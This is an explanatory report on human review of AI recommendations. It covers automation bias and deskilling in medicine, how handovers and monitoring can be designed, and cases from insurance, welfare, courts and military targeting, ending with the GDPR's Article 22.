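In **anchoring**, people who see an answer before they have thought about a case tend to start from that answer and adjust it too little. Advice attributed to a person can also be an anchor. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. But anchoring can't explain why people in the heart-sound experiment gave up correct answers they had already committed to.

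**Trust earned by past reliability.** Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 96% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right about 86% of the time, so the doctor should usually give way. If the AI breaks down and is right only half the time, it is right in only 20% of their disagreements and giving way is usually a mistake, but the doctor can't tell from any single case whether the AI has broken down.

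It therefore makes sense to defer to a reliable system, and people go wrong when they misjudge whether it is still reliable. Schlicker's participants had read the 96% figure and then seen the AI do well on ten recordings. As the AI got worse, the people who answered first stayed as accurate as before in their initial answers, but they lost confidence in those answers sooner than participants lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that these people doubted themselves instead of the AI.

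*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of radiology residents, reports a similar pattern. When residents kept their rating but changed how confident they were in it, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their initial judgment. This can matter even though the rating stays the same, because a resident who has become more confident without looking again has less reason to ask a colleague.

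**Rarity of errors.** The AI was wrong about half of the heart sounds and 30% of Dratsch's test mammograms. In the German screening study, by contrast, only 13 of the 14,133 examinations that Transpara did not flag contained a known cancer, or about one in 1,100. The high error rates in the experiments exaggerate the total harm that a real system would do. They may also make reviewers look better than they are. A radiologist who meets one missed cancer in a thousand examinations has more reason to trust the software and less practice in spotting its mistakes, so she may catch a smaller share of them. (The lopsided mix of referred cases can affect her accuracy too.)

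**Time pressure.** Accepting an answer is quicker than working one out, and the AI's marks take time to examine. AuntMinnie reports that Taib's readers took a median of 25 seconds over a case with no marks and 34 seconds over a case with four or more. If a department installs such software and keeps its old targets, radiologists have less time to look at the rest of the image. But Schlicker's participants had no such deadline and still missed the AI's decline, so lack of time can't fully explain why experts miss errors.

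### Does the expert's skill fade?

The remaining cause, loss of skill, works more slowly. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate, a common measure of a doctor's quality, is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

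Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for marking polyps in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from about three months afterwards. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

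The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than their unaided rate before it was introduced.

This was a before-and-after comparison, and more than the software changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy as before.

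A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
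|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes falls of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, whereas the Polish estimate was a fall of 31%. The Norwegian trial is therefore some evidence against a lasting loss of that size, although the two studies measured different outcomes and the Norwegian one excluded small polyps.

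Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the software is gone, which would make it more like a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. The Polish situation is more relevant to referral, because experts often have AI support for some cases and not others.

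Some doctors doubt that lost skills matter much. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, "they don't need to open the belly" because the technology can handle many of those complications. His comparison works if the AI will eventually need no human backup, but a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors still needs her own unassisted judgment.

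### Designing the handover

A deployer can influence most of these causes through the handover, meaning what the expert sees, in what order, and what happens if she disagrees.

**Asking for the expert's answer first.** The heart-sound experiment is evidence against relying on this alone. In earlier research, however, answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice, and the German radiologists, reading unaided, found every known cancer that the software had failed to flag. The difference may lie in how disagreements were handled. Participants in the experiment decided alone whether to change their answers, whereas in the German unit a radiologist's suspicion sent the case to a conference whatever the software's score. A hospital that asks for the expert's answer first should therefore also prevent her from quietly withdrawing it, for example by sending disagreements to a second person. This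 takes more time, but Schlicker and colleagues note that it may help to preserve diagnostic skill.

**Hiding the AI's prediction.** In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, which used wildlife conservation data, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) found that people judged referred cases more accurately when they knew the AI had referred them but did not see its prediction. Hiding the prediction makes sense when a system refers the cases it is least sure about, because those predictions are the most likely to be wrong. It makes less sense when the software refers a case because it has found something. The doctors at the German conference needed to see the mark on the 69-year-old woman's breast because it was their reason for looking again. The wildlife study also doesn't show how large the benefit would be among radiologists.

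**Showing uncertainty.** Dratsch recommends showing the probability of each output, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Low scores seem to have reassured Taib's readers about false alarms, which gives the recommendation some support. But a probability is useful only if it is well calibrated, and when the AI gives a wrong output a high probability, the number makes the error more persuasive. A score beside each mark also doesn't help readers find a cancer that the software has not marked, although a score for the whole examination might.

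**Explaining the output.** The usual explanations are approximations that a second program computes after the prediction, such as a coloured map of the areas that influenced it. Sánchez notes that they don't reproduce the model's computation, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may increase trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. It seems more useful to give the expert something to check against the case, such as a link to the test result that the model relied on, than an account of the model's reasoning.

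**Reviewing a finished draft.** In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Google researchers had a language model interview patient-actors by text. The model wrote up each case with a proposed diagnosis and plan for a primary care physician to review afterwards, and was not allowed to give the patients individual medical advice itself. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other physicians did the same interviews under the same restriction. The model's drafts were better than theirs, and so were the decisions after review. Reviewing a draft also took physicians less time than a full consultation had taken in earlier work.

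This is good evidence for the arrangement as a whole, though the clinicians were working under unfamiliar rules. It is weaker evidence that the reviewers catch errors, because a physician who approved every good draft without reading it would also have made good decisions. Reviewers need the full conversation as well as the model's summary, because they can't tell from the summary what it left out. They also need a way to contact the patient, because the conversation won't contain answers to questions the model never asked.

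### Test cases, caseloads and monitoring

Dratsch also suggests that people who feel accountable for their own decisions show less automation bias, which would give accountability a practical benefit. But even a doctor who feels accountable can't see a problem that only shows up across hundreds of cases, so finding those problems is the hospital's job.

A hospital could plant test cases, as airport security does when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. It could add old mammograms with known outcomes to the worklist, some with a deliberately wrong AI output, and remove them before they led to a recall letter. Staff would then know how often reviewers catch errors, and reviewers would see errors often enough to stay alert.

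Reviewers need to hear their results, though. Half the heart-sound recordings were in effect planted errors, but most participants learned nothing from them because nobody told them when they were wrong. Twenty cases are also too few to rank individuals. If a radiologist catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. A department can still learn something useful by pooling its readers' results.

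Counting overrides takes less work, but the count is hard to interpret. Sánchez notes that a rate near zero may mean that reviewers accept everything or that the AI is accurate, while a high rate may mean that reviewers are tired of alerts. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases. Over 500 cases, a perfect reviewer would override it ten times, and a reviewer who caught half the errors would override it five times. Chance could easily produce that difference, and a reviewer who missed every error but overrode ten correct answers would have the same count as the perfect one.

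A cap on caseload would give experts more time for each case. The caseworker imagined earlier, who approves 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, has 2.4 minutes for each, and a cap of 40 would give her 12. The evidence for caps is indirect and comes mostly from research on fatigue and time pressure. Schlicker's experiment suggests that extra time won't help people who don't know what to look for. A cap also forces the deployer to hire more experts or refer fewer cases. But an expert probably can't examine a file in less time than it takes to read it, so the organisation should at least time a careful review before it sets a target.

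Monitoring an AI's overall performance can reveal problems that reviewers can't see in individual cases. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals installed before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw those alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't judge the program's overall performance.

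A simple way to monitor the AI is to count how often it flags a case. Transpara flagged about 8% of examinations in the German study. If a fault halved that rate, a radiologist reading 50 examinations would see about two flags instead of four and suspect nothing. A programme reading 2,000 would see about 80 instead of 160, a large enough drop to notice.

But this monitor would have failed in the heart-sound experiment. Each block had ten recordings, five of them abnormal. The AI labelled six recordings abnormal in the first block, then seven, six and five. In the last block it got every answer wrong, but its share of "abnormal" answers was correct because it called all five normal recordings abnormal and all five abnormal ones normal.

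Comparing the AI's answers with doctors' unaided answers would have revealed the fault. Suppose the unaided doctors were right three times out of four and made their mistakes independently of the AI. Their first answers would then have differed from the AI's in about 30% of cases in the first block and 75% in the last. This is another reason to ask for the expert's answer first. Even if answering first doesn't help her override the AI, the hospital can use her answers to detect that the AI has broken. Schlicker and colleagues likewise want hospitals and developers to share the work of detecting malfunctions, since they can track changes across many patients.

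A hospital can't tell from this kind of alarm whether the AI or the doctors have changed. To find out, it needs confirmed diagnoses, which may take years in breast screening, or a panel to reread a sample of the cases where the AI and the doctors disagreed.

### What the decision record must contain

An expert's signature shows that she approved a decision, but not whether she examined the case. After a bad outcome, both she and the patient may need to know whether she did.

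Existing standards cover part of this. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, Elnaeem (2026) describes American guidance that a signed ultrasound report must give the reason for the examination, the findings in standard terms, a conclusion and a comparison with earlier scans. It must also mention any significant discrepancy between the preliminary and final reports. Elnaeem adds that the person who does the scan should record when and how AI contributed.

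To reconstruct a referred decision, a later investigator would need somewhat more:

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The images, notes and files available to the expert | Whether she had enough evidence to judge the case |
| The software version, the threshold and the output exactly as she saw it | What advice she received |
| Her first answer, with a time that shows whether she had seen the output | Whether she had an opinion of her own |
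| Which files she opened, when, and how many other cases she had that day | Whether she had a realistic chance to examine this one |
| Her final decision, with a reason that refers to the case | Why she agreed or disagreed with the AI |
| The confirmed outcome, added later | Who was right |

People reduce the reason to a formality more easily than any other entry. Sánchez cites the ethicist Daniel Sokol's recommendation that doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting AI advice on grounds other than that the system produced it, and should write that justification down. "Agree with AI, low risk" fails this test, but "The density on the left is unchanged since the 2023 images" passes if the software's output didn't already include that finding, because the radiologist could then have learned it only by comparing the images.

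Recording more than the final decision matters more when a doctor accepts the AI's output than when she overrides it. An override at least shows that she didn't simply copy the AI, but if only the final decision is recorded, no one can tell whether she checked the output before accepting it.

Reviewers can still fake a good record. A file may be open on the screen while a doctor answers the phone, and a language model can write a plausible reason in seconds. An investigator should therefore look at many records from the same reviewer. One approval after eight seconds might be an easy case, but 300 in a row with the same wording are strong evidence that the reviewer wasn't examining the files.

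Writing a specific reason for every case would also take up much of the time that referral is supposed to save, and with a clearly normal mammogram there may be nothing specific to write. For those cases, a programme could have the software log the radiologist's first answer and reading time, and ask for a written reason only when she disagrees with the AI or changes her answer, or when the case is part of a random sample of the rest.

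## What happens when insurers, courts and public agencies use expert review?

Rubber-stamping, which means approving AI recommendations without examining the case, can be an organisational practice as well as a personal failing. One reviewer who writes 300 identical approvals in a row may be careless, but if everyone in her department does it, the employer has probably set up the work that way. An employer can cause rubber-stamping without ordering it, for example by keeping the file off the reviewer's screen or setting a target that leaves no time to open it.

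The doctors in the experiments had nothing to gain from agreeing with the software. In insurance, the employer often saves money when the reviewer agrees with the software, and in welfare and war the employer saves time. The evidence is also weaker than the evidence from breast screening, because much of it comes from leaked documents and lawsuits.

### Cigna: 100 hours for 300,000 denials

In late 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed he was short of vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, one of the doctors the company employs to review claims, signed the denial letter. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that she had denied about 60,000 claims in one month of 2022.

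She was using a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software compares the code for a test with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers that test necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, who can sign off on the denial. Cigna says this is simple sorting and involves no AI. The software is primitive, but the doctor's position would be much the same if a neural network had made the recommendation.

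According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. Former employees said the doctors did not see any patient records.

Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which both sides set out their positions. The company says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. According to the Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company also said that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

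Even by Cigna's account, the doctor saw little that the software had not already compared. She could confirm that the codes didn't match, but she couldn't tell from them whether the patient needed the test, so more time to review the same information would not have helped much.

Cigna's review seems to have been so thin because of cost. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor then reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay small claims without question. In 2014 it estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would let it refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A proper review of each refusal would probably have cost more than that. The two figures come from different sources, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Cigna's only realistic options were to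 pay these claims or deny them almost unread.

Cigna replies that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. The company says the check comes after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. It adds that a doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim, and that patients treated within its network should not receive a bill. These points are fair for the programme as a whole, but the medical directors review only the remaining 6% of claims.

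For those claims, the main safeguard is an appeal, and Cigna expected only about 5% of people to make one. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would stand unless the patient's doctor resubmitted the claim. Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor turned him down because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. He won only when an independent doctor reviewed his medical record, seven months after the test.

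Cigna also says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. But it sent them monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and signing the denial was the quickest way to clear one. An incentive to work fast is enough to make reviewers agree. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report that Debby Day, a former medical director who took longer over her cases, said her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. She was finding mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, including one that listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby.

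Customers sued Cigna in 2023, alleging that it used an algorithm to deny their health claims. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits but let others proceed, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports. The customers' health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. The judge refused to read that requirement as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He ruled only on whether the allegations would support a case if true, and no court has yet decided whether they are true. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can cover other customers.

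### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

nH Predict is a program that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, has used it since 2019 for members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within America's public health insurance for older people.

As UnitedHealth Group describes it, the arrangement protects patients well. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that care coordinators, who are nurses and other licensed professionals, may approve further care but may not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that the care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. Only they can deny coverage, and the company says they review each case individually before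 doing so and don't rely on nH Predict.

However, NaviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%, according to an AI Incident Database summary of reporting by STAT, a medical news site. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. When employees argued that a patient needed a longer stay, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

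For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. The Online News Association's *Denied by AI* describes the 1% as an overall target, so a coordinator could presumably let one patient stay longer if others left early. But every patient who recovers slowly would still make the target harder to meet.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. UnitedHealth says coordinators also use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. A medical director who ignores the prediction might therefore still be reviewing a patient's case on a particular day because of it. Pressure on the coordinators affects which cases reach a doctor and when, even if it never affects the doctor's reasoning.

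STAT reporters Ross and Herman found at least one case in which a NaviHealth medical director cited the prediction, an estimate of 16.6 days, when asserting that a patient no longer qualified for coverage. The patient's insurer was not UnitedHealth, so the case is evidence about NaviHealth's practice but not about UnitedHealth's own plans.

UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, according to a Senate report quoted in an article filed with the North Dakota Legislature (2025). This doesn't show that the nH Predict program caused the increase, because NaviHealth took over the reviews the same year the program arrived, and stricter reviewers could have had the same effect. The figures also cover requests for advance approval, whereas the reported targets were for the length of stays already under way. UnitedHealth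 says that medical directors never relied on nH Predict to deny such requests, and that coordinators stopped using it for them in May 2023.

In the lawsuit over nH Predict, which also began in 2023, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) postponed the question of whether the program makes coverage decisions. The plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that expert reports and the decision on a class action were still to come in August. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare again in July, citing newer findings from government inspectors.

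### Michigan: staff with the same bad data

A public agency provides one of the few cases where error rates are available for decisions made with and without staff. From late 2013 to mid-2015, a computer system called MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud among people claiming unemployment benefit in Michigan. The state later reviewed some of the cases the computer had decided alone and found that 93% of those decisions were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state's unemployment agency has accepted that figure, which its director, Dale (2023), cited in an official letter.

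Staff had some involvement in roughly 28,000 further cases. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these, upholding 7,582 and reversing 6,872 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The interim reversal rate was 47.5%.

The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved. We can't credit staff with the whole difference, because nobody assigned the cases at random and they may have received the easier ones. "Some level of staff involvement" could also mean that staff did very little. Even with staff involved, almost half of the fraud accusations were wrong, and those errors did serious harm to the people accused.

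The agency's explanation suggests why the staff did not do better. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged people's quarterly wages. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in January, loses her job and starts claiming benefits in February. Her wages average $400 a week over the 13 weeks of the quarter, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. An official who checks the computer's conclusion against the same average will agree with it. To find the mistake, he would need her pay records or her account of what happened.

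Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a second fault. Because of a problem importing data, the system often accused people based on incomplete information.

The agency stopped making fraud decisions automatically in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. The state agreed to wider reforms in 2017, according to Bridge Michigan, and later hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million.

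### Allegheny: staff with the right records

Call workers on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had better information than the software they used. They decide which reports to investigate, and since 2016 a program has scored each report by the predicted risk to the child. During the program's early use, a fault produced wrong values for some of the inputs about families' previous contact with child welfare services, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low.

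De-Arteaga and colleagues used a program's scoring errors as an accidental experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they compared the scores workers saw with the scores the program should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

They could do this because they did not depend on the score. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out that workers had access to the correct history in the county's data systems. They had also heard what the caller said. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had no second source of information.

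The result is encouraging but limited. The workers missed some of the wrong scores, and a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the program should have calculated, whether or not it was wrong about the child. Workers could also detect this fault by looking up a record. If the program had used correct records but given them the wrong weight, the records would not have revealed the problem.

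### Dane County: a score that changed little

Judges have more independence than any of these reviewers. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit another crime, and recommends a decision. In a randomised trial, the judge received the PSA in only some cases, chosen at random.

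The first analysis of interim data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) by Imai and colleagues, found that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It also found hints that the scores made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men who had high scores.

It is harder to establish whether the decisions got better, because when the judge requires cash bail, researchers can't see how the person would have behaved if released on a signature. They can get round this by comparing the randomised groups. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, and 560 of those released without the PSA stay out of trouble, compared with 580 of those released with it. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, about the same number in each would have stayed out of trouble if the judge had released everybody. The 20 extra successful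 releases therefore mean that about 20 fewer people faced cash bail unnecessarily.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to a slightly updated version of the trial's data. It found that the PSA did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, and that automatically following its recommendations would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge made, whether or not the judge was given them. Automatic decisions would also have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often on non-white people than on white people.

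The judge mostly kept to her own view rather than automatically following the recommendations. If they were too harsh, as Imai and colleagues suspected, she was doing her job. But the county gained little from producing the scores. These results come from one county and interim data, so other judges might use the PSA differently. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, where the researchers also know what information the judges had. That should make it easier to tell when a judge had good grounds to disagree.

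### Maven and the school in Minab

In the American and Israeli war on Iran, people had to make decisions within a much faster process. Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, uses AI to help military staff find and select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

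On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Reports agree that more than 100 children died. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the cause had not been officially established.

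The public knows about the cause of the strike mainly from officials who spoke to reporters. Erfan, who writes an openly partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg investigation that cites people involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They blame flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Some headlines go further. One on the French technology site Developpez.com, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, calls the AI the origin of the strike, but the article's summary lists overuse of Maven as only one contributing factor.

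Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The company and the officials could both be right, because a program that correctly processes an old record of a building will still give the wrong answer if the building has since become a school.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. According to a June report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

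It is hard to tell how much review a final human decision involves at this speed. A single officer approving a thousand targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. Ten officers on duty around the clock would have about 14 minutes per target, and 50 would have more than an hour. The number of people who approved the targets and what they looked at matter more than the total number of targets.

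The officers may also have examined many of the targets before the war began, and an unhurried review months earlier could be better than a rushed one on the day. But a building's use can change, so somebody would have to check a recent image shortly before the strike. If the officials are right about the old images, a reviewer with an hour per target would still have missed the school without a newer source.

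Supporters of such systems argue that they make strikes more precise. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven's early use began there, and found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. This before-and-after comparison can't show that Maven caused the rise, because the number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed. Still, the evidence from Somalia doesn't support the claim of greater precision. Palantir has made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

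### What separates the cases

| Case | Time per case | Information beyond the software's | Authority to disagree | Pressure to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna, 2022 | 1.2 seconds, which Cigna disputes | Almost none | Yes, formally | Monthly scorecards of cases cleared |
| UnitedHealth, from 2019 | Unclear | Clinical records and contact with the patient | Coordinators approve, only doctors deny | Reported targets of 3%, then 1% |
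| Michigan, 2013–15, cases with staff | Unclear | Apparently little | Unclear | Unclear |
| Allegheny, from 2016 | A hotline report | The caller's account and the correct records | Yes, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | The effort of asking a supervisor |
| Dane County trial | A court hearing | The arguments and facts of the case | Full | Little |
| Maven, 2026 | Unclear, about 86 seconds if one person decided | Reportedly old images | Yes, formally | The pace of the campaign |

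Time per case, the figure news reports emphasize, means little by itself. The radiologists in PRAIM typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal and still found some cancers. A trained reader can assess a normal image quickly, and the evidence she needs is in front of her. Cigna's doctors would have needed longer, mainly because they would have had to open a file first.

Formal authority to disagree with the AI doesn't distinguish the cases very well either, since nearly every organisation here can say that a person had it. Allegheny made some scores harder to override, but its workers were still more likely to override wrong scores than right ones.

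Independent information seems to matter most. The Allegheny workers and the Dane County judge used such information, whereas the staff in Michigan apparently made the same mistake as the computer. But information may not be enough. UnitedHealth's coordinators knew the patients, but if STAT's account is correct, they could lose their jobs for acting on that knowledge.

Six cases can't prove this, and they are not a fair sample. Reporters looked into Cigna, UnitedHealth, Michigan and Maven because people had been harmed or had complained, while researchers chose Allegheny and Dane County because they could get good data there. Agencies that let researchers in may also run better systems.

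Outsiders rarely learn what happens to a reviewer who keeps disagreeing, because personnel files are private. The UnitedHealth case may provide some evidence. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors.

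## What does the law require of human review?

The judge in the Cigna case had to interpret the wording of customers' health plans to decide whether a doctor who only pushes a button has made a medical decision. The European Union has had a general rule on this question since 2018, in its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### Article 22 and the reviewer in name only

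Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. Refusing someone a state benefit has a legal effect, and the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online loan application as an example of a similarly serious effect. The EU's highest court treats this right as a ban, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

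Article 22 doesn't apply if a person really decides before the output takes effect, because the decision then isn't solely automated. If a person steps in only after a complaint, the decision still counts as solely automated and is allowed only under one of the article's exceptions.

Organisations therefore have a reason to assign a reviewer to every decision, even if the reviewer does nothing. But European regulators still consider a decision automated if someone routinely applies the software's result without any influence on it. They say the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. The EDPS calls it a myth that human supervision makes a decision non-automated, according to Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025). It also wants reviewers to be able to act independently "without fear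 of repercussions", according to the same law firm's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025). If STAT's account is correct, UnitedHealth's care coordinators did not have that freedom.

In its 2025 guidance, the Dutch data protection authority expects reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. An official in Michigan who checked a fraud accusation against the same averaged wages the computer had used would not have met this standard.

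Breaches can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links a fine of €825 million on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

### When a score is already the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the lending decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court.

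In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. On the first condition, the Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability. On the second, nobody disputed that the computers of the credit agency SCHUFA produced the score. On the third, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

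The Court worried that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another refuse the loan. After the ruling, a score used in this way is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Court left the German judges to decide whether German law provided an exception, which those judges had already seriously doubted.

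The ruling matters for referral because a bank employee may well sign the refusal, but the score is still the decision if the bank nearly always follows it.

But "almost all cases" describes only how often the bank agrees with the score, and people can agree for good reasons. A loan officer who studies every payslip and one who reads nothing may both agree with an accurate score 97% of the time. The Court didn't have to distinguish between two such officers because, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. A bank that wants to show its officers really decide would need the kind of record described earlier, with the files they opened and their reasons.

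### A lender and an emergency department

Suppose a bank buys credit scores and receives 1,000 applications from people with low scores. Its officers refuse 980 and record no reasons. The SCHUFA ruling almost certainly applies, so the scores themselves need a legal basis under Article 22. At a second bank, officers check income and rent, and lend to 300 of 1,000 similar applicants. Those officers make the decision themselves, using the score as one piece of evidence among several. The Court set no percentage, so a bank that refuses 900 can't be sure whether the ruling applies.

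If a bank calculates its own scores, there is no information gap, and the only question is whether its officers have any real influence. The bank could also stop using officers to review decisions and argue that automation is necessary for the loan contract. It would then have to give every refused applicant access to someone who can reopen the case.

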